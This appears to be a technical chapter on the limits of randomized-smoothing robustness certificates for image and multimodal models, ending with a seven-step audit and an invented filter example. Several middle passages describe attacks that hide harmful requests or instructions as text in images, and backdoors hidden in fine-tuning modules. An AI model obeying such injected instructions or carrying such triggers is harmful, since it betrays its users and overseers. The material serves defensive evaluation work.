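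The theorem by Blum and colleagues includes a constant, so we can apply it to a real budget. To certify ℓ∞ attacks of size 16/255 for every image whose top class leads by more than 50 percentage points, the noise needs a typical size of at least 1.2 per value, which is more than the full range. Gaussian noise would need a σ of 36. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing an ℓ2 radius by √*d* is a nearly optimal way to certify ℓ∞ attacks. Their theorem supports this for how the noise grows with dimension, but not for the exact amount of noise, because 1.2 and 36 differ by a factor of 30.

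Yang and colleagues extend the result to noise that varies from image to image. As long as the certificate uses only the probability of the correct answer under noise, the ℓ∞ radius still shrinks as 1/√*d*, and the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii cannot grow with *d*. The theorem assumes that for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base model can still distinguish them after smoothing. This rules out noise so strong that it makes any model robust by making it constant.

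Yang and colleagues call this condition very mild. It seems stronger for ℓ∞, because two images are at distance 1 if a single value differs by the full range, and a classifier of large photographs does not need to detect a change in one pixel. Cohen and colleagues observe that doubling an image's width and height lets a model tolerate twice the noise. √*d* also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The limits therefore do not make higher-resolution photographs harder to protect, but they rule out a large ℓ∞ radius at the noise levels that models tolerate today.

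Kumar and colleagues prove a second limit that gives a quick way to test a claim. For Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise and two classes, the certified ℓ∞ radius is at most 4σ√(log(1/(1 − p_A)))/√*d*. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, the highest provable p_A is about 0.99993. At σ = 0.5 the limit is then about 4 grey levels, so a claimed ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 based on one vote share must be wrong.

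### Using more than the vote share

Measuring the base model in a second way can rule out the models that limit the certificate. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* argues that the limits come from the certification method, not from smoothing itself. Ettedgui and colleagues probe the base model with extra noise distributions that the deployed system doesn't use, so they don't reduce its accuracy.

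In principle, enough measurements give the exact robustness of the smoothed model. The proof divides the space around the image into small cubes and measures the model's answers in each, so the number of measurements grows exponentially with *d*. Prior knowledge greatly reduces that number. For example, if the decision boundary is a cone with its tip at the image, two noise distributions are enough to find the cone's angle. For real networks, Ettedgui and colleagues leave unsolved the hard optimisation problem of finding the worst base model that fits all the measurements.

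*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts this idea into practice by measuring, besides the usual vote share, how often the base model answers A when the noise vector is shorter than some cutoff. The half-space classifier behind the usual bound gets some of these noisy copies wrong. If the base model gets them all right, that rules out the half-space, and the worst classifier that still fits both measurements loses fewer votes under attack.

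If the model makes no mistakes on a fixed share of the shorter noise vectors, Li and colleagues prove an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√*d* for large *d*. Dividing by √*d* gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ, which does not depend on *d* and equals 2.6 grey levels at σ = 0.5. The proof requires a noise distribution whose vectors vary widely in length, whereas nearly all ordinary Gaussian noise vectors in high dimensions have almost the same length. A finite sample cannot show that a model makes no mistakes, so the practical algorithm uses confidence bounds on the share of correct predictions, both over all the noise and over the shorter vectors alone.

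With 100,000 samples, the method certified consistently larger radii than the standard one on ImageNet and two sets of small images. This improvement weakens the argument against large ℓ∞ radii, but 2.6 grey levels is still far below 16. Other sources of information have helped less. Li and colleagues call the gains from measuring slopes marginal, and Yang and colleagues mention a method that uses many statistics of the base model but runs 100 times slower. A claim that goes beyond the limits should therefore name the extra measurement and include its sampling error in α.

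### Changes that no small ball contains

Many attackers have no reason to keep a change small. Anderson and colleagues distinguish imperceptible changes from inconspicuous ones, which people can see but do not find suspicious. Their example is a stop sign with a few stickers, which any driver would still recognise but a neural network can misread. A patch that covers 1% of a 224 × 224 image and changes its values by half their range has an ℓ2 norm of 19. A radius certified with Gaussian noise cannot cover such a patch, but masking methods such as CertVLA can certify against patches.

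Adding text to an image is an even larger change. Black letters that cover 1,000 white pixels make a change of length 55. The survey by Jain and colleagues describes attacks that put a harmful request in an image as text, so that the typed prompt looks innocent. In other attacks, the image contains instructions that the model treats as the user's. If the attacker made the whole image, such as a fake screenshot, the certificate has no clean original to refer to.

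Rewording can also exceed a text budget. "How do I get into a locked car?" and "What opens a vehicle when the key is missing?" mean nearly the same thing but share almost no words. Even inserting one word at the start shifts every later word by one position, so a certificate that counts replacements by position may count the whole text as changed. The meme certificates covered changes to only a few tokens.

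An attacker can also make a harmful request openly, without changing the input. If the model usually complies with such a request, a valid certificate guarantees that it will keep complying.

The proof doesn't cover attacks on training either. Jain and colleagues describe backdoors that attackers hide in the small add-on modules people use for fine-tuning. The model behaves normally until a trigger appears. A certificate computed for the backdoored model on a clean image is still valid, but it covers the same image with the trigger added only if that change is within the certified radius.

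#### The 2026 survey on end-to-end certification

Jain and colleagues classify 65 attack and vulnerability papers by the attacker's aim. They count 20 on making the model give wrong outputs, 21 on bypassing its safety training, 14 on taking control of its behaviour and 11 on corrupting its training, with one paper in two groups. In their view, certificates mainly address attacks in the first group, and only when the attacker's change is bounded. They write that certifying the fusion of inputs, text generation and instruction following end to end "remains challenging", and that attacks on safety and control are largely outside current guarantees.

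This judgement seems right. Xia et al. also say that smoothing a whole multimodal model is difficult and takes a lot of compute, and they leave ℓ∞ attacks and changes of meaning to future work. However, Seferis et al. and Delattre et al. certify safety verdicts, so part of the second group can be certified when the attacker makes small changes to an image or appends a few tokens.

The survey counts what researchers publish, which may differ from what attackers do. Its counts still show that a team with a good image certificate also needs other defences. Those in the survey include keeping trusted instructions separate from text found in images or documents, rejecting images that do not fit the application, and limiting which tools a model can use.

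### Valid certificates for wrong labels

Cullen and colleagues stressed that an altered image can have its own certificate for a wrong label. One way to produce such an image is to make a large, smooth change. Shading that gradually darkens a picture, from nothing at one edge to 50 grey levels at the other, has an ℓ2 length of about 44 but may look like uneven light. Random noise hides fine patterns much better than it hides smooth shading, so the shading stays visible in every noisy copy. If it leads the model to a wrong label, it can do so in almost every copy, and the near-unanimous vote gives that label a large certified radius.

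Ghiasi and colleagues showed in 2020 that attackers can construct changes of this kind on purpose.

### When rounding breaks the proof

The radius theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but a program that adds noise to a pixel value rounds the result to the nearest number its format can store. The set of possible results therefore depends slightly on the original value, and a base model could in principle use the last digits of a noisy value to work out the original. Such a model could tell noisy copies of two similar images apart much more easily than the theorem assumes. Because the theorem is meant to cover every base model, one such model is enough to invalidate the guarantee as the software computes it.

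An ordinary network is unlikely to depend on those digits, so the practical risk is probably small compared with the other problems here. But a certificate is supposed to be a proof, so a strict implementation restricts images and noise to a fixed grid of values, uses a version of the theorem for that grid, and rounds every bound in the safe direction.

### An audit in seven steps

The order of these checks saves work, because a failure at an early step can make the later numbers irrelevant.

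1. **Function.** Find out which output the proof holds fixed: a label, a verdict, a feature direction or an action. Then find out which inputs may vary. If the prompt is fixed in the proof, attacks on the prompt are not covered.
2. **Place of the noise.** Noise in the pixels gives a radius for images. Noise in an embedding gives one for embeddings, and converting it requires a proven Lipschitz constant, not an estimate. Check also that neither the noise nor the base model adapts to each input, since the usual theorem then does not apply.
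3. **Norm and scale.** Convert the radius to pixel values from 0 to 1, undoing any preprocessing. Then compare it with the measured length of the attacks that matter.
4. **Samples and α.** The formula needs a lower confidence bound, not the observed share, and the sample that picks the class must not also bound its share. For a majority vote, no radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/*n*)), which exposes some errors at once.
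5. **Threshold.** If the system decides by anything other than a majority, recompute the radius with a majority vote to see how much the threshold contributes.
6. **Clean accuracy.** Ask for accuracy without an attack, from the same smoothed model at the same σ. A filter also needs a false-alarm rate on harmless inputs.
7. **Deployed version.** The system in use must have the same weights, noise and decision rule as the one in the proof, and enough noisy copies to estimate the vote. An oracle counts as part of the system, so a new oracle requires new certificates.

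#### An invented claim

Suppose a company sells an image filter for a chat assistant and advertises it as "certified against attacks up to 0.5 on 92% of harmful images". The middle column gives the details from the technical notes.

| Step | What the company did | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Certified the verdict of a filter that reads only the image | The typed prompt and the assistant's replies are outside the proof |
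| Place of the noise | Added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 after preprocessing, with a fixed filter | The theorem applies, on the scale of the preprocessed image |
| Norm and scale | Measured an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 after dividing pixel values by about 0.27 | The radius is 0.13 in pixel values |
| Samples and α | Took 1,000 copies per image and put the observed share into the formula | The radii need recomputing with a lower bound, here at α = 0.001 |
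| Threshold | Blocked an image if more than 1% of copies were flagged | Most of the radius may come from the threshold |
| Clean accuracy | Tested only harmful images | The false-alarm rate is unknown |
| Deployed version | Used 20 copies per image to save time | The filter can miss attacks that the proof covers |

Spread evenly over the image, a change within the radius of 0.13 alters each pixel value by less than a tenth of a grey level. An attack with a budget of 16/255 per pixel value can make a change whose L2 norm is about 190 times that radius.

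With a threshold of 1%, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) + 2.33), where p_A is the share of flagged copies. For a radius of 0.5 on the company's scale, the base filter needs to flag only 37% of an image's noisy copies, compared with 97.7% under a majority vote. The company counted an image as certified if at least 373 of its 1,000 copies were flagged, but proving a share of at least 37% at α = 0.001 takes about 420. Suppose recomputing the radii reduces the share of certified images from 92% to 90%.

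The same threshold could make the filter unusable. If the base filter flags 2% of the noisy copies of an ordinary holiday photograph, the certified filter blocks that photograph. The company should measure how often this happens before it publishes any certified figure.

The deployed filter also differs from the certified one. An attack within the radius can push the share of flagged copies down to just above 1%. With 20 copies, the chance that the filter flags none of them and lets the image through is then 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 459 copies and a rule that blocks the image if any copy is flagged.

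The company could truthfully claim, "For 90% of our harmful test images, more than 1% of noisy copies will still be flagged after any change of ℓ2 length below 0.13 in pixel values. For each image, this guarantee has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The filter we deploy checks 20 copies and may miss an image changed this way up to 82% of the time."
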